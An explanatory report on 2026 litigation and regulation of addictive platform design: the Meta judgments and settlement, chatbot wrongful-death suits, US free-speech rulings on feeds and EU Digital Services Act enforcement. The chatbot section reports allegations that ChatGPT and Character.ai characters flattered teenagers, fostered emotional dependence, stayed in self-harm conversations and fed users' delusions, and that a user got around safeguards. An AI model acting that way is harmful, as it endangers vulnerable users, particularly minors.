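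The judge's decision dealt more directly with engagement than the jury's did. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports that he found Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations to keep people on its platforms, and had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared the platforms to factories and psychological harm to children to their pollution. McRitchie had made much the same argument to the Delaware court about Meta's effects on outsiders, but lost because company law was the wrong tool for this kind of harm, which nuisance law exists to address.

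Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention. The money is meant to pay for repairing the damage, although some reports called it a fine. With the jury's penalties, the total is $942 million, according to the New Mexico Legislature's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The briefing describes the award as covering five years of mitigation, so the fund works out at about $113 million a year, in a state of about two million people.

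The judge also ordered changes to protect children on the platforms. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment historic, but KANW (2026), a local radio station, reports that he also complained about decades-old laws that limit his office's power to protect children online. He presumably meant Section 230.

Public nuisance is a risky theory on appeal. Several states used it against opioid makers, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product. An appeal court could apply the same reasoning to a lawful feed.

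### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta went on trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and settled eight days later. The trial combined consumer protection claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey with claims by 29 states that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (The Star, *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement*, 2026). California's lawyer accused Meta of hooking and keeping users, collecting their data and concealing the damage, according to Fortune (2026).

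Published accounts disagree about who signed the settlement and how much Meta will pay. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) counts 51 attorneys general and lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) also gives 47 states. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are missing from California's list. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, count 52 attorneys general. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, refers to "four dozen" states, which would also make 52 with the District and the three territories, but California's list doesn't show which state would be the 48th.

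Bansal and Hendrix put the most that Meta can owe under the multistate settlement at $17.1 billion, which California rounds to $17 billion and spreads over ten years. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) includes Texas's separate agreement, for a total of about $18 billion. All of these figures are maximums. The privacy group EPIC points out that Meta will owe roughly 30 per cent of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions. That leaves about $12 billion guaranteed under the multistate deal, or $1.2 billion a year, which is around 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

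California's announcement described the deal as awaiting court approval. PPC Land reports that the court entered the consent judgment, a settlement enforceable as a court order, the same day, 26 August. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Many of the design terms cover features that the families in the federal case couldn't challenge directly. The table compares the 2023 ruling with the terms in California's announcement.

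| Design at issue | Could families sue over it as a design defect? | What Meta agreed to for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No default time limit | No | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| No block at night | No | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it |
| Ranking for engagement | No | An option to have a feed that isn't personalised |
| Feed with no end | No | No change announced |
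| Filters that alter appearance | Yes | A ban on filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Weak parental controls and age checks | Yes | Stronger versions of both |

The states obtained more on time limits than the 2023 ruling would suggest, probably because a company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and block notifications to them overnight and during school hours. An independent auditor will check compliance, and Meta says most of the terms must stay in place for ten years.

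The announced terms do little to restrict ranking. Teenagers may choose a feed that isn't personalised, but Meta can go on ranking the default feed for engagement. X users had the same kind of choice, and only about a quarter of those in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had picked the chronological feed for themselves. The announcement mentions no limit on Meta's internal goals for time spent or return visits, and no change to autoplay, one of the main features in Kaley's case. Its only performance figure is a requirement to respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

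In terms of the formula from Meta's researchers, the settlement adds conditions but does not change the objective J. Suppose one teenager spends 50 minutes a day on the apps and another spends four hours. The two-hour limit halves the second teenager's use, unless a parent lifts it. Meta may still optimise its ranking system to raise the first teenager's use from 50 minutes to 120.

If TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the nightly block grows to nine hours. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument is self-interested, but experiments give it some support. When researchers made Facebook less toxic, people spent a little more time on other sites. A rival that keeps its old design would gain some of the time users no longer spend on Meta's apps, so Meta has a reason to want the same rule for everyone, even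 if it costs Meta several billion dollars more.

Torrez criticises the settlement in Fortune's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026), saying it lacks safeguards his state had already won at trial.

### The school districts

School districts across the United States have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for the cost of extra counsellors, discipline and lost teaching time. In March 2026, Michigan Public put the number of pending cases, including those brought by families, at about 2,000. The settlement with the states didn't end these lawsuits.

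The two judges also disagreed about the school districts' claims. Kuhl dismissed them in 2024, reasoning that any harm to a school results from harm to its pupils, who can sue for themselves. The same year, Gonzalez Rogers let most of the districts' negligence and nuisance claims continue in federal court, so the districts' prospects now depend mainly on the federal cases.

School districts have to prove more steps than Kaley did. A district must show that the design made its pupils use the apps more, that the extra use made enough of them distressed or disruptive, and that the school spent money as a result. It must also separate this spending from costs caused by the pandemic and by teenagers' other problems. But a district can use attendance and staffing records covering thousands of pupils, and the defence can't attribute patterns in those records to one family's history.

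### Garcia and the question of chatbot speech

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.ai. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human to keep children talking, and that it had used the conversations to train its models.

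The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the characters' replies were speech protected by the constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. She wrote that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) She left the company free to argue this again later and accepted that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The ruling therefore didn't decide that chatbots have no free speech protection, although it is often overstated that way.

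Conway also held that the app was a product for some of Garcia's claims. Garcia could sue over defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas that the characters expressed. The social media cases separate design from content in roughly the same way, but the line is harder to draw for a companion chatbot. In Kaley's trial, jurors could consider autoplay without considering the videos. A chatbot's main feature is the text it writes, so a plea for the user to stay is both content and design.

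In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No court made findings about what the company had optimised for or whether this contributed to Sewell's death.

Character.ai did not invoke Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. The immunity covers information provided by someone else, but a chatbot's maker generates the replies with its own system. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on online recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond selecting other people's posts and would not be protected. A company could respond that a user supplied the harmful content, either in a prompt or when designing the character. That argument would be stronger for Character.ai, where users design characters, than for a general assistant.

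### Raine and the later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT over several months. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They alleged that the company rushed out GPT-4o to beat a rival and designed it to encourage emotional dependence through memory, flattery and human-sounding warmth.

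In October 2025, Adam Raine's parents added a claim about engagement to their lawsuit against OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI had once told its model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told it to stay in the conversation instead. They also alleged that OpenAI weakened its safeguards again in February 2025 to keep people using the product, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to about 300.

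If OpenAI's internal documents confirm this, they would be direct evidence that the company traded safety for use. But a developer might also tell a chatbot to keep talking for the user's sake, because people who work on suicide prevention often advise against abandoning someone in distress. Adam may also have used the chatbot more because his condition was worsening. The wording of the instruction isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI's test results and the messages between the people who approved the change might be.

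OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 response, it said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also invoked Section 230.

That month, seven more suits accused OpenAI of releasing a dangerously sycophantic model. Four concerned suicides, and people who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions brought the other three. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced the paranoia of her son, who killed her and then himself. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies.

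OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update, which added a reward based on users' ratings, gives the claimants good evidence about the company's targets beyond their own allegations. But the updated version was available for only a few days, so it can't by itself explain harm that built up over months. A claimant would still have to link the version she used to the replies that hurt her.

Plaintiffs in chatbot suits have an advantage on that last step over those in social media suits, because the full conversation usually survives. A jury can read what the system wrote to the user, when it did so, and how the user answered. Kaley's lawyers had no evidence that direct, and they couldn't ask the jury to blame the content even where they knew what she had seen.

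### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from user engagement, approve characters, and test for harm to children before and after release.

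The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which lets it require answers from companies that nobody suspects of breaking the law, so the orders are not evidence of wrongdoing. But companies had to provide facts that outsiders can rarely get. For example, a company might have to say whether it had estimated how much extra revenue a more affectionate character brings in. The FTC can use the answers to decide whom to investigate.

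The FTC's 2026 subpoenas are part of an investigation of possible violations. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The reported subjects don't include engagement targets, but an investigation into safeguards could still reach them if the FTC found that what a company told users about safety didn't match how it chose its models.

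### The case for the defence

Lawyers divide causation into two questions: whether a product can cause a certain kind of injury, and whether it did so in a particular person. The companies dispute both. Meta disputes the first by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram give this some support, because the average effects were small, though the participants were adults. On the second question, the defence in Los Angeles pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse in Kaley's home, and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor in her problems.

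The exclusion of content also lets the defence argue that the feed's pull must come at least partly from the videos, for which the companies are immune. Nobody would scroll for hours through an endless feed of blank posts. Kaley's side could reply that the same videos would have held her for less time without autoplay and notifications. No witness could observe how long she would have watched without those features, but the companies run A/B tests on exactly this kind of change. Their results may be the best evidence of what a feature does, at least to the average user.

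The personal-choice defence is that people use these products because they like them. Zuckerberg asked the jury, if people weren't having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" One answer is temptation, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The defence is still serious for adults. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of social media use isn't due to self-control problems, and a court that ignored this would override choices people mean to make. The defence is much weaker for a child who starts at 6, though the companies can fairly question her parents' role.

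The jury's verdict also establishes little beyond Kaley's own case. At least nine jurors found her claims more likely than not to be true, on the evidence that each side's lawyers chose to present. The verdict binds only Kaley, Meta and Google. It awarded Kaley money but doesn't require either company to change anything. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether they blamed the scrolling, the notifications, the filters or the missing warning most. Biedscheid's ruling is more informative, because a judge who decides without a jury has to write down what he found and why.

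Kaley's case was a bellwether, so lawyers on both sides use its result to estimate what the other cases are worth. If each of the roughly 2,000 pending suits ended in the same award, the total would be $12 billion, about as much as the guaranteed part of the settlement with the states. Many claimants will have weaker evidence than Kaley, so the total could be far lower. But the prospect of such awards gives Meta's directors a reason to reconsider a profitable design, even if they care only about shareholders.

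## Does free speech law protect engagement-based feeds?

The free speech clause of the US First Amendment protects some choices about what a feed contains, but probably not a feed that only predicts what each user will click on. In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether that kind of feed is protected. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that Meta, TikTok and YouTube were unlikely to show that their personalised feeds are protected expression, and the companies appealed. Meta can agree to almost any limit in a settlement, but a law imposing the same limit has to satisfy the First Amendment.

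### When arranging other people's speech is expression

An editor who picks ten letters out of a hundred expresses a view about what is worth reading. The Supreme Court protected this kind of choice in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), when it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they didn't want to carry. If ordering a feed is like editing a newspaper or organising a parade, then a law about how feeds are ordered regulates speech.

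A judge therefore asks whether the law restricts expression at all. If it doesn't, the legislature needs only a rational reason for it. If it does, the judge applies one of two tests:

- Strict scrutiny applies to most laws that depend on what speech is about or what it communicates. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses.
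- Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that restrict speech regardless of its content. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny, and a ban on political loudspeakers after 10 p.m. would face strict scrutiny.

The choice of test affects how much evidence a state needs. In *Brown* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression but not that they caused it. Much of the research on teenagers and social media has the same weakness, so a law regulating feeds would be at serious risk of failing strict scrutiny.

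### What *Moody* decided

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Politicians in both states thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both laws.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms engage in expression when they remove, label or demote posts under their own content standards. The result is a compilation of other people's speech that reflects the platform's judgement, as a newspaper's opinion page reflects its editor's. Texas could not force Facebook to carry a different balance of views simply because the state preferred it. The Court still sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered.

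In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the Court was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked in a separate opinion whether a platform expresses anything if its algorithm automatically shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. She also doubted that a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

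### What California and New York restrict

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, define an addictive feed in nearly the same way, as one in which posts by other users are "recommended, selected, or prioritized for display" based on information associated with the user or the user's device. The table shows the main rules for users under 18, most of which a parent can lift. The California column shows each rule's status after the August 2026 ruling.

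| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed | Needs a parent's consent; enforceable | Needs a parent's consent |
| Time on a personalised feed | One hour a day by default; enforceable | No limit |
| Notifications | None at night or in school hours; blocked by a court | None about the feed from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Like counts | Hidden by default; blocked by a court | No rule |
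| Who sees a minor's posts | Only connected users by default; enforceable | No rule |

Minors may still search for posts, follow creators, exchange private messages and use a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Platforms may still remove posts that break their rules.

The laws restrict what information a feed may use, but neither definition mentions engagement or any other optimisation target. A feed that used a teenager's history to show her fewer hostile posts would count as an addictive feed. A feed that showed every user the most commented-on posts in the country would not, although it might promote posts that provoke outrage.

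California's law currently covers only users a company knows are minors. From 1 January 2027 it will cover everyone the company hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult, under rules the state's attorney general must write. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after its attorney general issues final rules. The rules she proposed in September 2025 would cover platforms whose users spend at least a fifth of their time on engagement-based feeds.

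### The first challenge to SB 976

NetChoice sued over SB 976 before it took effect. In December 2024, Judge Edward Davila blocked the law's limits on notifications and its requirement to report how many minors use each service, but left most of the law in place. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely agreed in September 2025.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote for three judges that feeds lie on a spectrum. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. One that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not". The court couldn't place the feeds of NetChoice's members on this spectrum without knowing how each one worked, and NetChoice had described only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in any detail. So the members would have to bring their own cases.

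NetChoice had also brought a facial challenge, which asked the court to strike down the feed rules for everyone. *Moody* had just made such challenges harder to win. The challenger has to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. If SB 976 covered 1,000 services and NetChoice proved that three of them had expressive feeds, the court would still know nothing about the other 997. Nelson wondered whether the law reached ESPN, Airbnb or chess.com, and admitted that the required showing may be unrealistic.

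The judges did block the rule on like counts. A like count is a message, so a rule against displaying it depends on content and must pass strict scrutiny. The rule failed because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or taught families to use them. The default setting that lets only connected users see a minor's posts applies whatever the posts are about, so it faced the less demanding test of intermediate scrutiny and survived.

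### The feed as a mirror

Meta, TikTok and Google brought their own cases, with evidence about their own feeds. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) refused on 5 August to block the feed rules. The companies had argued that a personalised feed conveys the message, roughly, "we think you will find this interesting". He replied that such a feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because that person finished the last few, not because its managers think cats are good.

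The companies pointed out that their employees design these systems and chose to maximise engagement. Davila held that setting this objective is not expressive on its own. If higher courts agree, a company will find it hard to defend an engagement target as speech.

He contrasted personalisation with written content rules. When YouTube bans posts that promote voter suppression, people at YouTube have judged such posts to be bad. These rules usually apply first and determine which posts the ranking system may score.

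In practice, the ranking itself can contain judgements about quality. Facebook tried to demote posts that users considered bad for the world, and X's formula subtracts points for predicted reports. Davila's partial answer was that one expressive element doesn't make the whole feed expressive. But he also wrote that *Moody* "expressed skepticism" about personalised feeds, when Kagan had only declined to address them. And he took his description of feeds as "dumb pipes" from a separate opinion by Justice Samuel Alito that only three justices supported.

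Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, thinks the ruling gives other states a template. She also reports that at the June hearing California cited a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed. The example is awkward for the state because the more California relies on harm from particular content, the more its law looks like a restriction on that content.

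The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further facts could change the result. On 21 August he refused to block the law during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would do them irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In September the companies took the same request to the appeals court (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)). California's attorney general filed his defence of the law in the Ninth Circuit in early October (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)). The state has also gone further, with a newer law that bars social media companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features (Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*).

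### Why similar laws lost elsewhere

In September 2024 a federal judge blocked a Utah law that would have switched off autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications on minors' accounts. The law seemed milder than a ban on personalised feeds, but it defined the companies it covered by whether they let users interact socially. The judge held that this singled out social speech, so he applied strict scrutiny. He found too little evidence that social media caused the harm, and noted that the law left the same features alone on other sites. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar objection to California's SB 976, because that law's definition covers any service that personalises users' posts, whether or not it is social.

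Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day on each social media app for children under 16, but a federal judge blocked it in early 2026. California's one-hour default has survived so far. It covers only the personalised feed, whereas Virginia's limit cut off everything on the app, including videos the child had searched for.

A Colorado law required platforms to warn minors about the health effects of social media once the minors had used an app for an hour in a day, or if they used it late at night. A federal judge blocked the law in November 2025 because it made companies deliver a disputed message. Courts allow the government to require plain factual disclosures, such as a list of ingredients, but the science on social media is too contested for a health warning to qualify easily.

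Florida has had more success with a law that directly uses an engagement metric. It bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms that have features such as endless scrolling and where at least a tenth of daily users under 16 average two hours or more a day. In November 2025 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce the law during the appeal, reasoning that the law probably didn't depend on content and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

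A state's chances thus depend heavily on how it drafts its law. The kind of challenge also matters. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of an injunction against another California law on children's online safety. Reuters' *US appeals court voids most of injunction* (2026) reports that NetChoice was again unlikely to prove the whole law invalid on its face.

California could still keep SB 976 even if courts decide that feeds are speech. The Ninth Circuit has held that the law's coverage doesn't depend on content, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply. The state could then point to children's health, the parental opt-out and the content minors may still see. Its case would be weakest on the law's definition of the feeds it covers, which includes harmless personalisation as well as the harmful kind.

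### Two orders of the same posts

In the invented example from the first section, post B comes first when a comment counts 15 times as much as a like, and post A comes first when a comment counts five times as much. Suppose two feeds use these weights to rank the same posts for the same reader, and that post A is a photograph of a new library and post B is an angry attack on the mayor.

The best argument that neither feed expresses anything is that changing a post's meaning would not, by itself, change either feed's order. If someone rewrote post B as an equally angry defence of the mayor and the predictions stayed the same, both feeds would keep their order, whereas a newspaper editor would notice the difference. Davila quoted EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), which made this point by describing the companies' choices as "designed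 to evaluate users, not messages".

The best reply is that the predictions are identical, so the reader's behaviour can't explain why the two feeds differ. They differ because somebody at the company chose 15 or five. If they chose five because they think quarrels make a bad feed, they made the same kind of judgement as an editor who keeps quarrels off the front page. A commercial motive doesn't remove protection either, since a tabloid editor who picks the headline that will sell the most copies has the same rights as one who picks the headline he admires.

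This reply works well if someone chose a weight for the kind of conversation it would produce, but badly if the company kept whichever weight won an A/B test on time spent, because that choice required no view about the posts. Two companies could therefore use the same formula and deserve different protection, depending on why they adopted it. Emails that help an injured user prove that a company wanted more screen time would also weaken the company's claim to be an editor.

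SB 976 avoids part of this problem. A company could keep a comment weight of five for teenagers and apply it to the average user's chance of commenting on each post. It would lose only the prediction about the particular teenager, which is the part of the ranking that most closely mirrors the user. The company could still act on its own preference for fewer quarrels.

Users have rights too, including a right to receive speech. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, makes this argument for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the appeal. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, likewise objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. Davila answered that they can search for it. But YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and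 a teenager with a rare illness may not know whose videos would help. The Indian experiment with random feeds also suggests that people value personalisation. The objection based on users' rights is stronger than the companies' claim about their own message, because it doesn't require the feed to express anything. It is weaker here than it would be against a law that removed the videos, because minors can still follow accounts and search, and a parent can restore the feed.

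### What follows for chatbots

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, a state can't easily argue that they merely reflect its users. The judge in Garcia declined, at an early stage, to treat chatbot replies as speech, but left the question open. Nelson called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark".

A company could claim protection for its chatbot's replies in two ways. It could argue that the replies carry out its own editorial directions, such as written principles about honesty or politics. On the Ninth Circuit's spectrum, this claim would be stronger for a chatbot trained on such principles than for one trained only on users' approval, which may repeat users' opinions back to them. The company could also rely on its users' right to receive information, which doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company meant a particular sentence.

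The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, describes a trade-off that companies might expect. Material a platform adds itself may get less immunity under Section 230, but should then get more free speech protection as the platform's own expression. The firm thinks Davila's order puts this trade-off in doubt. A chatbot company could end up with neither defence, at least for features that a court regards as product design.

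Some limits on how companies train chatbots will be much easier to defend than limits on what chatbots say. If a like count is a message, then a ban on telling users "I'll be lonely without you" almost certainly restricts content, assuming that a chatbot's words are speech. State statutes that control what a companion chatbot may say face this risk. A rule that forbade companies to reward a model for longer sessions with children would apply before the chatbot had written anything, and would not depend on the subject or viewpoint of its replies. A company might object that the rule still changes what the chatbot writes. But the company could still train the chatbot to express any opinion, as long as it didn't choose the wording by how long children stayed.

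## How does EU law restrict addictive design?

EU law restricts addictive design mainly by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. No EU law in force bans endless feeds or autoplay outright, or forbids companies from optimising for engagement. In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws, neither yet adopted, that would go further. The KIDS Act would ban addictive features for users under 18 and switch off engagement signals in their feeds by default. The Digital Fairness Act would let consumers of any age turn addictive features off.

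Addictive design means product features likely to cause compulsive or excessive use. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in the articles that create duties.

Like American law, EU law protects free expression, and it also protects the freedom to run a business. But legislators may limit both if the limits are proportionate to a legitimate aim. European disputes about feeds have therefore focused more on how risky a product is and whether the company has done enough to address the risk than on whether ranking is speech.

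### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 27, every online platform except those run by small businesses must explain its recommender system in its terms and conditions. It must name the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. A platform could probably comply by writing that it favours videos a user is likely to watch for longer, because people tend to find those relevant. A careful reader could roughly infer the optimisation target from that, but the company does not have to disclose the weights.

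Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A list of the most-watched videos in the country would qualify, so users can avoid personalisation but may still get a feed ranked by engagement. Platforms can also keep the personalised feed as the default.

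An Amsterdam court enforced this modest right against Meta in October 2025. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised feed after they had chosen another one. The court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice, and Meta said it would appeal.

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA also cover only the very large services, but they can restrict the engagement target itself. A company must assess the serious risks that its design creates, including risks to minors, elections, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. It must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. If an assessment found that ranking by watch time kept many 14-year-olds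 up past midnight, and that reminders made no difference, the company might have to rank their videos by something else, although no article of the DSA mentions watch time.

Kaley's lawyers in Los Angeles had to prove that Instagram and YouTube had contributed to one person's illness. Under the DSA, the Commission has to show that a company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it. That is much easier than proving individual harm when the average effects are small and researchers still argue about causation. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion on its 2025 revenue, roughly what it guaranteed to pay the American states over ten years.

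### Minors and the 2025 guidelines

Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, calls this duty very vague and says that platforms got a clearer idea of what it requires only when the Commission published guidelines in the summer of 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, so a company may protect minors in other ways, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it judges compliance.

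The guidelines advise platforms to give explicit signals priority over implicit ones in their recommenders. Explicit signals are those a young person gives deliberately, such as choosing a topic, answering a survey or reporting a post. Implicit signals are inferred from behaviour, such as how long someone watched. In terms of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this means giving more weight to the reflective self's preferences. A like falls between the two kinds of signal, because it is deliberate but people often give it in half a second.

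According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the guidelines run to more than 60 pages and also recommend disabling by default any features that can contribute to excessive use. These include autoplay and streaks, which count the consecutive days someone has used a feature and reset to zero after a missed day. The European Commission (2026) planned to evaluate the guidelines during 2026 because technology and social norms change quickly.

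### The TikTok Lite case

The Commission's fastest success concerned TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in spring 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers.

On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings, alleging that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, particularly the risk of addiction among children. It also threatened to order a suspension. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently and not to launch a similar programme, and the case closed after 105 days.

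The TikTok rewards case was easy for several reasons. TikTok rewarded users directly for engagement, so nobody had to infer its aim from internal emails. The feature was new, and Article 34 plainly required an assessment before launch. TikTok could also drop the rewards without changing its main app. Since the case ended in a commitment, the Commission never had to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone, and no court reviewed its reasoning.

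### The findings against TikTok's main app

The case about the main app has moved much more slowly. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on 6 February 2026. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. The company can inspect the evidence and respond before any final decision.

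One charge is that TikTok assessed the risks badly. The Commission argues that constantly rewarding people with new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". In its view, TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A product team might count a rise in either of these engagement metrics as a success, but the DSA can oblige the company to treat it as a warning.

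Measuring only total time would miss much of this. Two 15-year-olds could each spend 70 minutes a day on TikTok, one in a single sitting after school and the other by opening the app 40 times, several of them after midnight. Their average daily minutes would be identical, but the Commission's two indicators would single out the second teenager.

The other charge is that TikTok's remedies don't work. The Commission found its screen-time tools easy to dismiss, and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. Documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company give this some independent support. Since 2023, TikTok has set a default daily limit of 60 minutes for teenagers, who can enter a passcode to continue. NPR reported in October 2024 that, according to the documents, the tool cut teenagers' use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in TikTok's own tests.

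The Commission said TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. Most of these changes, like the terms of Meta's American settlement, would add conditions to the system without changing its objective. Adapting the recommender could mean changing the objective, but the Commission did not say what TikTok should optimise for instead.

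TikTok called the findings false and without merit, and said it would challenge them by every available means. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine, and TikTok can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The company could also offer commitments again, though giving up the endless feed would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up the vouchers was. In late September 2026, Galissaire still described the findings as preliminary.

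### Meta and the call for a "youth mode"

The Commission's investigation of Facebook and Instagram, which began in May 2024, also covers possible addiction and the danger that children get stuck in a run of similar posts. Galissaire reports that in its preliminary findings of April 2026, the Commission instead accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of children under 13 getting onto its platforms.

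The EU's cases against TikTok and Meta are easy to confuse. In May 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the EU was acting against TikTok's addictive design and that "the same applies to Meta". But the reason she then gave, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Plans New Rules Targeting Addictive Design on TikTok, Meta*, was that Instagram and Facebook don't enforce their own minimum age.

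Pressure for general rules grew over the summer. On 13 July an expert report recommended that platforms make their products safe before children use them. The next day members of the European Parliament demanded a "youth mode" for children, with addictive features and targeted advertising turned off. The South China Morning Post headline *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) attributes this to the EU as a whole, but the demand came from lawmakers and put no legal obligation on any platform. Two months later the Commission put much of what the report and the lawmakers had called for into a draft law.

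### The KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would set an age limit of 15 for opening a social media account. Its design rules would cover everyone under 18 and turn much of the 2025 guidelines into binding law.

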